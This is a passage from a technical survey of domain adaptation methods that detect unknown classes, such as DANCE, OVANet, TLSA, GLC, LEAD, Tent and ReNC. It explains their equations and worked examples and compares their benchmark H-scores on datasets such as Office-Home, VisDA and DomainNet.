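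For source pictures, the signs are reversed. If birds are missing from the target, the discriminator should easily recognise a bird as a source picture, so the bird's $d'$ is high and its weight is low. The entropy term helps less here because training makes the classifier confident about nearly every source picture, whether or not its class is shared. In a later method, CMU, Fu and colleagues replaced the entropy with a mixture of entropy, confidence and agreement among several classifiers.

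Like OSBP, UAN trains on source and target batches together. It also needs a value for the threshold $w_0$. Saito and Saenko (2021), in *OVANet*, list the thresholds of both UAN and CMU as "validated", and they object that validating on labelled target images violates the task's assumption that the target has no labels.

UAN did not prevent negative transfer. Saito and colleagues tested it in 2020 on Office-Home, which has 65 classes of everyday objects in four visual styles. UAN raised accuracy from 54.6% to 58.8% when source and target had the same classes, but lowered it from 57.0% to 34.2% when the target lacked some source classes. On VisDA, where each domain had classes the other lacked, UAN scored 47.3%, although You and colleagues had reported 60.8%. Saito and colleagues attribute such gaps to when training stops. Choosing the best stopping point for each test gave figures close to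 the published ones, but a user without target labels cannot tell which point is best.

### DANCE: a memory of the whole target set

The 2020 paper's own method, DANCE, compares each target picture with a memory bank of all the others and with the known-class prototypes. For picture $i$ with features $f_i$, the similarity to item $j$ is

$$p_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(F_j^\top f_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(F_k^\top f_i/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = 0.05$$

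where $F_j$ is either a stored target feature or a prototype, and all vectors have length 1. A clustering loss lowers the entropy of these similarities, which moves the picture closer to whatever is already nearest. The low temperature sharpens the competition. If a raccoon's features have a product of 0.9 with another raccoon's and 0.8 with the dog prototype, the other raccoon gets 7.4 times as much weight. Unknown pictures can therefore gather around each other instead of around a known class.

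A second loss separates known from unknown pictures by the entropy $H(p)$ of the classifier's output. It uses a boundary $\rho$ and a margin $m$ of 0.5:

$$L_{\text{es}} = \begin{cases} -\,|H(p) - \rho| & \text{if } |H(p) - \rho| > m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \rho = \frac{\log K}{2}$$

Training makes confident predictions more confident and uncertain ones more uncertain, but pictures with entropy near the threshold $\rho$ don't contribute to this effect. At test time, DANCE rejects pictures whose entropy exceeds $\rho$.

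This boundary requires no labels and no guess about how many unknowns there are, but it depends awkwardly on the number of known classes. A prediction spread evenly over $\sqrt{K}$ classes has an entropy of $\frac{1}{2}\log K$, so with nine known classes, DANCE rejects an unknown picture only if it looks about equally like at least three of them, and with 300, at least 17 or so.

Saito and Saenko tested DANCE on North American birds, with 300 known and 255 unknown kinds and no change of domain. It rejected 4.6% of the unknown birds. With 300 known kinds, DANCE rejects an image only if its prediction is more uncertain than an even split among about 17 kinds, and an unfamiliar sparrow probably resembles just a few known sparrows.

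### OVANet: a rejection boundary for each class

OVANet takes its boundary from the distances between known classes. Besides the ordinary classifier, it trains one small classifier per known class, which outputs the probability $q_k(x)$ that a picture belongs to class $k$ rather than to anything else. For a source picture of class $y$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{ova}} = -\log q_y(x) - \min_{j \ne y} \log\big(1 - q_j(x)\big)$$

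The minimum selects the wrong class that currently has the highest score for the picture. If a picture of a dog gets 0.8 from the dog classifier, 0.1 from the frog classifier and 0.3 from the bird classifier, the loss is 0.22 for "dog" plus 0.36 for "bird", and the frog classifier is not trained on this picture. Saito and Saenko explain the choice with cats, dogs and turtles. If the cat classifier were trained mostly on turtles as negative examples, it could place its boundary halfway between cats and turtles and accept many unknown animals as cats. Training on dogs puts the boundary much closer to the cats.

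OVANet also trains on target pictures with a second loss, weighted by 0.1, that lowers the entropy of every one-against-all classifier. This moves each classifier's output closer to a clear "yes" or "no". At test time, the ordinary classifier picks the nearest known class, and OVANet rejects the picture as unknown if that class's one-against-all classifier gives it less than 0.5. For example, if a raccoon's nearest class is "dog" and the dog classifier gives it 0.3, OVANet rejects it.

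The tests of OVANet's individual components are more informative than its overall scores. One test used DomainNet, a large collection with 345 classes in several visual styles, and went from photographs to paintings. Selecting the hardest wrong class raised the share of unknown pictures the system rejected from 11% to 74%, but raised the AUROC only from 0.661 to 0.676. The selection barely improved the separation between known and unknown pictures, and nearly all the improvement in rejection came from where the system placed the boundary between them.

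Saito and Saenko also left out the target loss and trained OVANet on source pictures only. Its H-score on the same test fell only from 51.9% to 49.7%, still above UAN (43.6%) and DANCE (47.3%), which had both adapted to the target. On Office, the target loss mattered more, raising the average H-score from 77.9% to 86.5%. The source-only results weaken the claim that a fixed screen must fail in a new environment. Part of the trouble with the early fixed screens was a badly placed threshold, which source data alone can improve.

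### Objections to adapting and separating together

OSBP, DANCE and OVANet all push a picture further towards its initial classification as known or unknown, so they rely on most pictures of known classes being classified correctly at the start. Ren, Guo and Yan (2026) argue in *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* that this is often false, because a known class can differ more between two domains than an unknown class differs from a known one. For example, if dogs are a known class and wolves are not, a cartoon dog may be further from a photographed dog than a photographed wolf is. No single cut-off on distance would then accept the cartoon dog and reject the wolf.

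They suggest that the assumption still holds within the neighbourhood of one class's cluster. Their method, ReOT, therefore matches source and target pictures by optimal transport, which maps one set of points onto another with the least total movement. A mask blocks matches between pictures with different labels or pseudo-labels, and the amount of matched mass indicates whether a picture belongs to a shared class. The mask still depends on the model's guesses about the target.

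*In defense of the two-stage framework for open-set domain adaptive semantic segmentation* (2026), which deals with labelling every pixel of an image, objects to separating unknowns and adapting at the same time. It argues that an earlier single-stage method causes negative transfer among known classes. Li and colleagues' 2026 method, JAUA, first gives pseudo-labels to the target images it is most confident about, then adds the others gradually over many rounds. This should keep early mistakes out of the alignment, except for those the method makes with high confidence at the start.

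### Benchmark results from 2019 to 2025

The table gives H-scores for targets that lack some source classes and contain some unknown ones. The upper four rows come from Saito and Saenko and use a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The lower five come from *Training-Free Label Space Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (Lee, An and colleagues, 2025) and use CLIP's image network.

| Method | Network | Office-Home | VisDA | DomainNet |
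|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAN (2019) | ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 30.5 | 41.0 |
| DANCE (2020) | ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 4.4 | 33.5 |
| CMU (2020) | ResNet-50 | 61.6 | 34.6 | 48.3 |
| OVANet (2021) | ResNet-50 | 71.8 | 53.1 | 50.7 |
| No adaptation | CLIP | 79.1 | 67.8 | 55.8 |
| DANCE | CLIP | 83.6 | 66.6 | 55.1 |
| OVANet | CLIP | 80.5 | 56.6 | 62.0 |
| TLSA (2025) | CLIP | 91.3 | 86.3 | 75.4 |
| TLSA with self-training | CLIP | 93.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 |

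DANCE has an H-score of 4.4% on VisDA, while its own paper reports 69.2% for the same split of classes, the best result in that comparison. The two figures are compatible because the 69.2% is an average over seven classes, six known ones and "unknown". A system that classifies 80% of known pictures correctly and rejects just over 2% of unknown ones would get about 69% on that average and about 4% on the H-score.

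In the CLIP rows, the model without adaptation beats every ResNet-50 method on all three datasets. Lee and colleagues also averaged results over 16 tests covering four datasets and all four relations between source and target classes. The model without adaptation averaged 62.9%, OVANet 62.2% and DANCE 61.6%. DANCE beat the model without adaptation by almost three points in the eight tests that included unknown classes, but trailed it by about five in the other eight, mostly because of results in the partial setting.

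Kuniaki Saito and Donghyun Kim, who created DANCE with two colleagues, also co-wrote this comparison, so hostility to the older methods is unlikely to explain its results. But the comparison kept CLIP's image network frozen, which puts methods like DANCE at a disadvantage because they work by changing the features.

### Aligning names instead of pictures

Lee and colleagues based their method, TLSA, on a pilot experiment. They gave CLIP the names of the source classes present in the target and the true names of the unknown classes. With these names and no further training, CLIP beat the existing universal adaptation methods. TLSA is designed to recover these names from the target images.

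A second model, BLIP, which answers questions about images, names the object in each target picture. TLSA asks BLIP five differently worded questions and uses the majority answer. It then removes names that WordNet, a lexical database, lists as synonyms of source classes.

Many awkward names survive this step. BLIP called one picture of a monitor "Panasonic", and "bag" is not a synonym of "backpack" in WordNet although the two describe the same objects in Office. TLSA therefore compares each picture with all the source names and discovered names in CLIP and takes the highest-scoring ones. It sets a cut-off for each picture:

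$$\tau_{\text{set}} = \min(\tau_{\text{gap}}, \tau_{\text{avg}})$$

Here $\tau_{\text{avg}}$ is the mean of the top scores and $\tau_{\text{gap}}$ is the score just below the largest drop between consecutive scores. If any source name scores above the cut-off, the picture counts as known. Suppose a picture's top five are "raccoon" at 0.31, "badger" at 0.30, "dog" at 0.24, "bird" at 0.20 and "frog" at 0.19. The mean is 0.248 and the largest drop ends at 0.24, so the cut-off is 0.24. Only "raccoon" and "badger" exceed it, and neither is a source name, so the picture counts as unknown. For a picture of a backpack, "bag" and "backpack" would probably both exceed the cut-off, so the picture would count as known.

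The last filter counts how often each name occurs in the whole target set and drops names that occur no more than 1% as often as the most common class. If the most common class has 500 pictures, a name must occur at least six times to be kept. The remaining names join the source names in a CLIP classifier, and TLSA rejects any picture that gets one of the discovered names. This final rule needs no threshold, but it works only if the unknown class is common enough for its name to pass the filter. If a large collection had only three pictures of raccoons, the filter would drop the name "raccoon".

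TLSA uses the source's class names but none of its images. An optional second stage, self-training, trains a small added module on the model's most confident pseudo-labels, balanced across classes. Self-training raised the average over the 16 tests from 82.3% to 83.9%, but the H-score on DomainNet fell slightly because the model got better at classifying images of known classes and worse at rejecting images of unknown ones.

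In *Target Semantics Clustering via Text Representations for Robust Universal Domain Adaptation*, He, Wang and Zhang (2025) also use language. They look for the centres of the target's classes among text representations, which domain shift hardly affects, then keep those centres fixed while refining the model. As with NegLabel, much of the gain may come from pretraining, because the unknown classes in these benchmarks are everyday objects with familiar names.

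### What joint adaptation consumes

According to *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (2026), domain adaptation differs from methods that update a model while it is in use in that it requires target data to be collected in advance.

Methods that train on the target collection also read it many times. DANCE trains for 10,000 steps with 36 target pictures in each, or 360,000 in total, counting repeats. The DSLR part of Office has 498 pictures, so in a test that uses all of them, each is read about 720 times. One run took about two hours on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory. For the 55,388 real photographs in VisDA, a memory bank with 2,048 features per picture takes up about 450 MB, in addition to the source and target pictures.

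Some methods also assume a proportion of unknown pictures instead of estimating it from the data. The 2020 method ROS uses the mean confidence on the target as its threshold, which rejects about half of the pictures whatever they contain. Saito and Saenko found that ROS did poorly when unknown pictures were rare. They chose OVANet's one setting on a single pair of Office domains, and the 2020 DANCE paper chose its settings on the same pair. Both choices required labelled target pictures from that pair, but none from the other datasets.

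Most of these demands end with training. OSBP, UAN, DANCE and OVANet then classify one picture at a time with the network alone, and the source pictures and memory bank can go. JAUA is an exception. Its classifier is a weighted sum of similarities to every source and target picture,

$$h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m_s+m_t} \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i)$$

so it has to keep a representation of all of them in use. Fitting it also involves a table of similarities between all pairs. For the roughly 208,000 pictures in the whole of VisDA, that table would take about 170 GB at 4 bytes per number, unless the software approximates it. Other researchers have gone in the opposite direction: GLC and LEAD adapt without the source pictures, and COMET adapts to a stream.

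The usual test also favours adaptation to a fixed collection. Saito and Saenko state that they train on the source and target pictures together and then evaluate on those same target pictures, and the 2020 paper does the same. The target labels stay hidden, but the unknown objects in the test have already shaped the features and the boundary. The H-scores for DANCE and OVANet therefore measure how well a system sorts a collection it already has, not how it would handle a raccoon that arrives the following week when the collection contained none.

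## Domain adaptation without the source data

The methods above train on source and target images together. A hospital that buys a diagnostic classifier may be unable to do this, because privacy rules can prevent the supplier from sharing the original training scans. Source-free adaptation instead adapts the trained network using only the hospital's unlabelled scans. Most of these methods still assume that the whole target set is available from the start and can be read many times.

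Without source pictures, a method can't align source and target features as DANN does. It can still use the network's weights, which hold some information about the known classes, and look for clusters among the target pictures. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough or whether the network's supplier must also train it in a special way. A method is loosely called source-free if it uses no source data during adaptation, but a stricter definition also requires it to work with a classifier trained in the ordinary way.

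### Special training at the source

Kundu, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, use the loose sense. In their method, the supplier trains the classifier to reject unfamiliar pictures before handing it over. The supplier makes artificial unknowns by cutting two source pictures of different classes along a random curve and joining the pieces. Dogs, frogs and birds yield three extra classes, one for each pair. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would yield 499,500, so they used only 600 of them. They argue that an unfamiliar animal shares parts with familiar ones, which makes these composites better stand-ins than unrelated pictures.

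During adaptation, each target picture gets a weight

$$w(x) = \max_{i \,\in\, \text{known}} \exp(p_i)$$

where the probabilities $p_i$ also leave room for the composite classes. A dog with a probability of 90% for "dog" gets a weight of 2.46, and a raccoon whose highest known-class probability is 30% gets 1.35. Adaptation pulls pictures with high weights towards the known classes and the others towards the composites. The finished system rejects a picture if its most probable class is a composite, so it needs no threshold.

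On Office, the method rejected 79% of unknown pictures, compared with 43% for UAN, which had access to the source data. On VisDA, the figures were only 36% and 20%. Each weight depends on a single picture, so the method has looser requirements for the target set than the strict methods below. But it needs special training that a user can't add to a network bought already trained.

*UMAD* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) requires a smaller change. The supplier trains two classifiers on top of one feature extractor, with an extra loss that pushes them to rely on different features. The inner product of their probability vectors measures how confidently they agree. If both classifiers assign a picture probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% across three classes, the score is 0.815. If one assigns 60%, 20% and 20% and the other 20%, 60% and 20%, the score is 0.28. The threshold is the average score of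 artificial pictures, each an equal blend of two target pictures.

UMAD needs a source model with two classifiers. Liang and colleagues count this as source-free because only the model leaves the source. Mussard, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series Representations*, call it "weak" source-free, and Schlachter and Yang exclude it altogether. UMAD isn't source-free under the strict definition, because an ordinary network has one classifier and training a second would require labelled source data. It also isn't fully universal, because the user has to switch off rejection when the target contains no unknown classes.

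### GLC: clustering once for every known class

Qu, Zou and colleagues (2023) dropped the special training in *Upcycling Models under Domain and Category Shift*. Their method, GLC (Global and Local Clustering), takes an ordinary classifier, freezes its last layer and retrains the feature extractor on pseudo-labels.

GLC begins by estimating how many classes the target contains. It tries a third, a half, one, two and three times the number of known classes. For each candidate, the K-means algorithm divides all the target pictures into that many clusters, and GLC checks how well each picture $x$ fits its cluster with the silhouette value

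$$s(x) = \frac{b(x) - a(x)}{\max(a(x), b(x))}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the picture's average distance to the rest of its own cluster, and $b(x)$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. If $a(x) = 2$ and $b(x) = 8$, the value is 0.75. GLC keeps the candidate that gives the best fit and doesn't revise it later.

Suppose there are 900 target pictures and GLC estimates that they contain nine classes, or 100 pictures per class. To decide which pictures show dogs, GLC takes the 100 with the highest "dog" probability and averages their features into a dog prototype. It then runs K-means on the other 800 to get nine centres that represent non-dogs. A picture is classed as a dog if its features are at least as similar to the dog prototype as to the closest of those centres. A raccoon with a similarity of 0.7 to the dog prototype and 0.9 to the centre of a raccoon cluster is rejected.

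GLC repeats this for frogs and for birds. If a picture passes the test for several classes, GLC gives it the label of the most similar one. If it passes for none, GLC gives it a pseudo-label that spreads probability evenly over the known classes. Outlier exposure trains a network to predict the same even spread for outliers.

If the target has no birds, GLC still picks the 100 pictures with the highest "bird" probability, and they might all be raccoons. But their average probability is usually low, so GLC multiplies similarities to the bird prototype by a factor of 0.75 plus a quarter of that average. With an average of 0.2, the factor is 0.8, and a similarity of 0.9 shrinks to 0.72.

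Some pseudo-labels will still be wrong. GLC therefore stores the features and predictions of all target pictures in a memory bank and finds each picture's four nearest neighbours there. A second loss pulls the picture's prediction towards the average prediction of these neighbours. This leaves the pseudo-label unchanged but counteracts it when the neighbours' average prediction differs from it. On VisDA, the clustering loss alone raised the H-score from 25.7% to 66.0%, the neighbour loss alone raised it to 57.3%, and the two together reached 73.1%. On Office, the neighbour loss alone did almost as well as both.

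After adaptation, the network classifies one picture at a time. GLC rejects a picture if the normalised entropy of its prediction, a measure UAN also uses, is 0.55 or more. With this cut-off, GLC accepts the dog from the UAN example (0.18) and rejects the raccoon (0.86).

In a test with animals, the source was 2,970 pictures from an image search and the target was 37,322 real photographs, with 30 known and 20 unknown species. GLC had an H-score of 79.1%, compared with 74.5% for DANCE and 70.8% for OVANet, although both used the source pictures. In another test, which transferred labels between two kinds of cell measurement, Qu and colleagues report 62% for GLC and 58% for the better of two specialist tools. In that test they searched for the best threshold for each method, which a user without labels couldn't do.

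### LEAD: a threshold for each picture

GLC's repeated clustering is slow. Qu, Zou and colleagues (2024) found that GLC took almost 15 minutes to compute its decision boundaries on DomainNet, while their new method, LEAD (Learning Decomposition), took 0.29 seconds.

LEAD looks at the directions in the feature space that the last layer ignores. A singular value decomposition of that layer's weights separates them from the directions that can affect the logits. LEAD scales each feature vector $z$ to length 1 and splits it accordingly:

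$$z = z_{\text{known}} + z_{\text{rest}}, \qquad \lVert z_{\text{known}} \rVert^2 + \lVert z_{\text{rest}} \rVert^2 = 1$$

If the last layer uses only the first two of three features, the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) has a known part of length 0.6 and a remainder of length 0.8. ViM's residual is similar, but its directions are computed from training images, whereas LEAD needs only the layer's weights. Qu and colleagues expect unknown objects to have longer remainders because the classifier never learned to use their distinctive features.

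Fog or an unusual background can also lengthen the remainder of a known object, so LEAD compares it with the remainders of the other target pictures. It fits a mixture of two Gaussians to all their lengths and takes the higher mean, $\mu_{\text{unk}}$, as typical of unknown pictures. For each known class $c$, it also computes the average remainder $\mu_c$ of the pictures with the highest probability for that class. The threshold for picture $i$ is

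$$\rho_{i,c} = \mu_c + \varepsilon_{i,c}\,(\mu_{\text{unk}} - \mu_c)$$

The factor $\varepsilon_{i,c}$ measures how close the picture is to class $c$. With $d$ as the cosine distance,

$$\varepsilon_{i,c} = \sqrt{\big(1 - e^{\,d(z_i,\,t_c) - 1}\big)\; e^{-d(z_i,\,w_c)}}$$

where $t_c$ is the class's prototype among the target pictures and $w_c$ is its weight vector in the last layer. At equal distances, closeness to $w_c$ counts for more, because the target prototype is misleading if the class is missing from the target.

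Suppose $\mu_{\text{dog}}$ is 0.5, $\mu_{\text{unk}}$ is 0.8, and photos of a dog in fog and a raccoon both have remainders of 0.66. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.6 for the dog and 0.3 for the raccoon, their thresholds are 0.68 and 0.59, so LEAD labels the dog "dog" and the raccoon "unknown". A single threshold of 0.65, halfway between 0.5 and 0.8, would label both "unknown". On Office-Home, individual thresholds gave an H-score of 75.0%, compared with 63.1% for one threshold halfway between the two means of the mixture.

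LEAD uses these thresholds only to make pseudo-labels. Its finished network rejects pictures by GLC's entropy rule, with the same cut-off of 0.55, and LEAD also uses GLC's neighbour loss. It still needs some clustering, because the number of pictures behind each prototype depends on the estimated number of target classes, which comes from K-means and the silhouette value.

### What a single batch can't supply

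GLC and LEAD train on batches of 64 pictures, but they draw these from a fixed set and use the whole set to compute the pseudo-labels. Office-Home's target has 60 classes in the main test, so a batch of 64 would contain about one picture per class if the classes were equally common. The table shows what would happen if each calculation had only that batch.

| Quantity | Used by | Calculated from | With 64 pictures of 60 classes |
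|---|---|---|---|
| Number of target classes | GLC, LEAD | K-means on the whole target set | too few pictures per class to form clusters |
| Prototype of a known class | GLC, LEAD | its most probable pictures in the whole set | about one picture, possibly of another class |
| Centres of everything else | GLC | K-means on the remaining pictures, for every known class | centres that rest on one or two pictures |
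| Four nearest neighbours | GLC, LEAD | stored features of the whole set | about one other picture of the same class |
| Typical remainder of unknowns | LEAD | mixture fitted to the whole set | a rough estimate |
| Split of the features | LEAD | last layer's weights | no change |
| Entropy for final rejection | GLC, LEAD | one picture | no change |

Small batches degrade the two-Gaussian mixture least because it models only one number per picture. It would still fail on a batch with no unknown pictures, because the two Gaussians would split the known pictures into two groups.

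The class count seems to matter less than the neighbours and prototypes. GLC did well in the Office-Home test even though it had 15 source classes, so the largest class count GLC considered was 45, well short of the true 60. To avoid labelling a raccoon as a dog, GLC needs another cluster centre closer to the raccoon, but that cluster can include other classes too.

Storing past inputs could make up for small batches. Schlachter, Wagner and Yang, who found that GLC does poorly when run batch by batch, describe an earlier method that finds neighbours in a queue of past inputs (*Memory-Efficient Pseudo-Labeling for Online Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation*, 2024). The queue holds the features of as many pictures as there are in VisDA's entire target set.

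### Offline results, 2021 to 2024

The table gives H-scores for targets that lack some source classes and contain unknown ones. All methods use a ResNet-50, and the figures come from the two papers by Qu and colleagues. UniOT, a 2022 method, trains with the source data.

| Dataset | Classes: shared / source only / target only | No adaptation | UniOT | UMAD | GLC | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
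| Office | 10 / 10 / 11 | 64.9 | 91.1 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Office-Home | 10 / 5 / 50 | 60.9 | 76.6 | 70.1 | 75.6 | 75.0 |
| VisDA | 6 / 3 / 3 | 25.7 | 57.3 | 58.3 | 73.1 | 76.6 |
| DomainNet | 150 / 50 / 145 | 43.7 | 52.0 | 47.1 | 55.1 | 50.8 |

Adapting without the source data lowered scores only slightly, if at all, in these tests. GLC scored about three points below UniOT, which uses the source data, on Office and one point below it on Office-Home, but scored higher on the two larger datasets. Both strict methods, GLC and LEAD, also helped when the target had no unknown classes. On Office-Home, with 25 shared and 40 source-only classes, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 72.5% with GLC and 73.8% with LEAD.

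The comparison with UMAD is less certain. On VisDA with six shared and six unknown classes, Qu and colleagues list UMAD at 66.8%, below GLC (72.5%) and LEAD (74.2%). Liang and colleagues had reported 80.2% for UMAD on the same split, which would put it first.

These scores now look modest. In the 2025 comparison by Lee and colleagues, CLIP's image network, without any adaptation, slightly outperformed GLC on Office-Home and DomainNet. Schlachter and Yang reply that such models are too large for many embedded devices, so they see source-free adaptation as mainly useful for compact networks.

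### Time series and the rejection threshold

*GLC++* (2024), a successor to GLC, adds a contrastive loss that helps the network distinguish between unknown classes. In 2026, Mussard and colleagues tested GLC++, GLC, UMAD and LEAD on recordings from body-worn sensors and on brain recordings made during sleep. They combined each method with seven feature extractors, including three large pretrained models.

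The fixed threshold had seemed harmless on images but caused problems here. Mussard and colleagues rejected inputs based on their highest softmax probability instead of entropy. On one set of activity recordings, GLC's H-score rose gradually as the threshold increased from 0.3 to 0.9, then dropped abruptly to zero. The best threshold also differed between domain pairs.

They therefore set the threshold after adaptation, by taking the highest predicted probability for each target example and splitting the histogram of these values into two groups. With one pretrained model, this raised GLC++'s score from 8.5% to 59.6%. It didn't always help, and in one sleep test it lowered GLC's score by almost 15 points. Setting the threshold this way also makes the final rejection step depend on the target set, although the threshold stays fixed once the system is in use.

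Source data mattered more on time series than on images. UniJDOT, which trains with the source data, reached 82.5%, 61.2% and 55.6% on the three datasets with its best feature extractor. The best strict source-free results were 59.6%, 52.2% and 49.5%. Even the source-free results relied on some target labels, which Mussard and colleagues used to choose the methods' settings on separate pairs of domains.

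## Adapting while the inputs arrive

A car's camera can enter fog within minutes, and the system must respond to each image immediately. GLC and LEAD don't suit this setting because they need the full collection of target images before they start. Online test-time adaptation instead updates the model, or only its detector, during use. Each input arrives once, and the system can later use only what it has stored from it.

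The main argument for learning from the stream is that a fixed detector goes out of date. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on ImageNet pictures and unknown pictures that had all undergone the same artificial corruption, such as noise, blur or snow. Averaged over 15 corruptions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.81 on clean pictures to 0.26, and that of a nearest-neighbour score fell from 0.76 to 0.38, leaving both worse than chance. These two detectors rely on a record of the training data, which can mislead them when the inputs change. The energy score, which keeps no such record, fell only from 0.86 to 0.76.

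An adaptive system could follow such changes, but it has to learn from unlabelled inputs, some of which belong to no known class.

### How Tent makes a model overconfident

Many methods build on Tent, which assumes that every input belongs to a known class. For each batch, Tent adjusts the network to lower the average entropy $H(p)$ of its predictions. It updates only the learned scale and shift that the batch-normalisation layers apply after standardising features with the batch's mean and variance. If fog has lowered the model's confidence on images of dogs, this should raise it again.

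The same step makes the model confident about raccoons. The slope of the entropy with respect to the logit $f_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial f_k} = -p_k\,(\log p_k + H)$$

and lowering the entropy raises every logit whose slope is negative. For a raccoon with probabilities of 60% for dog and 20% each for frog and bird, the slope is −0.26 for dog and 0.13 for the other two, so the update pushes the raccoon towards "dog". For a clear dog at 96%, 2% and 2%, the slope for "dog" is only −0.15. At the level of the logits, the raccoon has more influence on the update than the dog.

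*Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Gao, Zhang and Liu, 2024) measured the damage on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. Half of the images in each batch were house numbers with the same corruption, and the model kept its changes from one corruption to the next. Tent lowered the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.65 and accuracy on known objects from 81.7% to 79.4%.

They give two causes. Unknown inputs distort the batch's mean and variance, and lowering their entropy destroys the difference in confidence that a detector relies on. Their results suggest that the second cause matters more. Recalculating the mean and variance from the same mixed batches, without the entropy step, raised the AUROC to 0.80 and accuracy to 84.2%. On CIFAR-100-C, Tent raised the unadapted model's AUROC from 0.61 to 0.65, but recalculation alone raised it to 0.72.

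### Sorting inputs before learning from them

The simplest remedy is to adapt only on inputs the model classifies with confidence. OSTTA does this with Tent's objective, but it can't exclude an unknown object that the model confidently mistakes for a known one. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports that OSTTA's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 84.2%, against 79.1% for Tent. OSTTA's AUROC for detecting unknown inputs was 0.73, above Tent's 0.68 but below the unadapted model's 0.78.

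OWTTT, from Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Open-World Test-Time Training*, sorts inputs by their features instead. Its score $s$ is one minus the cosine similarity to the nearest source prototype. The scores of a mixed stream tend to have two peaks, and OWTTT places its threshold $\tau$ between them by minimising the spread within the two groups:

$$\min_{\tau}\; \text{Var}\{s_i : s_i \le \tau\} + \text{Var}\{s_i : s_i > \tau\}$$

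For scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.70, OWTTT chooses a threshold between 0.20 and 0.60 because the total variance within the two groups is 0.004, compared with 0.047 for a threshold between 0.15 and 0.20. It uses a running record of scores, so the threshold doesn't depend on a single batch. However, the rule always produces two groups, even when every recent input was known.

OWTTT also creates prototypes for unknown inputs. If an input is far from every existing prototype, its features become a new prototype in a fixed-length queue, which discards the oldest when full. Training then moves the features of likely known inputs towards their class prototypes and those of likely unknown inputs away from them. To guard against wrong pseudo-labels, another loss keeps the overall mean and covariance of the accepted features close to those of the source data. The supplier must therefore provide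 the source mean and covariance as well as the class prototypes.

UniEnt, the method of Gao and colleagues, also learns from the likely unknown inputs. A fixed copy of the original network compares each input with the source prototypes, and a mixture of two Gaussians, fitted to the batch's similarities, gives the probability $\pi(x)$ that the input is known. UniEnt then lowers the entropy of the likely known inputs, $K$, and raises that of the likely unknown ones, $U$:

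$$L = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{x \in K} H(p_x) \;-\; \lambda_1 \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x \in U} H(p_x) \;-\; \lambda_2 H(\bar p)$$

The last term, in which $\bar p$ is the batch's average prediction, stops the model from assigning everything to one class. A variant, UniEnt+, replaces the sharp division between known and unknown inputs with weights of $\pi(x)$ and $1-\pi(x)$. With $\lambda_1 = 1$, the first two terms cancel for an input that is equally likely to be known or unknown.

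Adding UniEnt to Tent raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10-C from 0.65 to 0.92 and cut FPR95 from 96% to 37%. UniEnt+ did slightly better, with 0.93 and 33%. The unknown inputs were house numbers, though, which look very different from the animals and vehicles the classifier recognizes, and they made up half of every batch.

### ReNC: the classifier's weights as prototypes

OWTTT and UniEnt both need source prototypes, which a buyer of a finished model may not have. ReNC, which Lin and colleagues published in August 2026, instead uses the weight vectors in the classifier's last layer as prototypes. It relies on neural collapse, a pattern in thoroughly trained networks where the features of each class gather tightly around their mean, and that mean points in the same direction as the class's weight vector.

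ReNC finds a threshold for each batch with OWTTT's variance rule and lowers the entropy of the accepted inputs only. It also encourages their average prediction to be even across classes. Because fog shifts the features, ReNC moves the prototypes too. If $n_j$ of the $N$ accepted inputs are closest to prototype $c_j$, and $\bar c_j$ is the mean of their features, the new prototype is

$$c_j^{\text{new}} = \kappa_j\, c_j + (1-\kappa_j)\,\bar c_j, \qquad \kappa_j = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \eta\, n_j/N}$$

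where $\rho$ and $\eta$ are settings. If both equal 1 and a quarter of the accepted pictures are closest to "dog", the dog prototype moves a fifth of the way towards their mean. If none are closest to "bird", the bird prototype stays where it is. This matters when there are more classes than pictures in a batch.

Lin and colleagues measured how well the assumed geometry holds, using a scale on which 0 is a perfect match and two unrelated patterns would score about 1.41. The value was 0.25 for CIFAR-10, 0.62 for CIFAR-100 and 1.20 for ImageNet. The ImageNet value is closer to the score for unrelated patterns than to a perfect match, although they describe all three values as low.

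Even so, ReNC did best on corrupted ImageNet pictures. With house numbers as the unknowns, it had an H-score of 53%, compared with 34% for the next best method and 20% without adaptation. Its lead was much smaller when the unknowns resembled the known classes. On CIFAR-10-C with corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures as unknowns, ReNC scored 72.6%, compared with 71.8% for the next best method and 68.1% for the unadapted model.

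In the same comparison, Lin and colleagues gave Tent their own filter, so it learned only from inputs the filter accepted. The filter may explain why UniEnt usually scored below Tent, apparently the reverse of what Gao and colleagues found. Lin and colleagues also removed OWTTT's source statistics, so their figures for it are a poor guide to the original method.

### COMET and the Gaussian mixture method

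The methods above assume that the stream contains all the known classes and some unknown ones. *COMET* (Schlachter and Yang, 2024) is designed to also work when known classes are missing or no unknown ones appear. Running GLC batch by batch didn't solve this problem, since on DomainNet it lowered the open-partial H-score from 43.8% to 31.0%.

COMET keeps two copies of the network. The student learns from each batch and gives the answers, while the teacher supplies the pseudo-labels. The teacher's weights $\tilde\theta$ are a slow average of the student's weights $\theta$:

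$$\tilde\theta_t = \alpha\,\tilde\theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t, \qquad \alpha = 0.999$$

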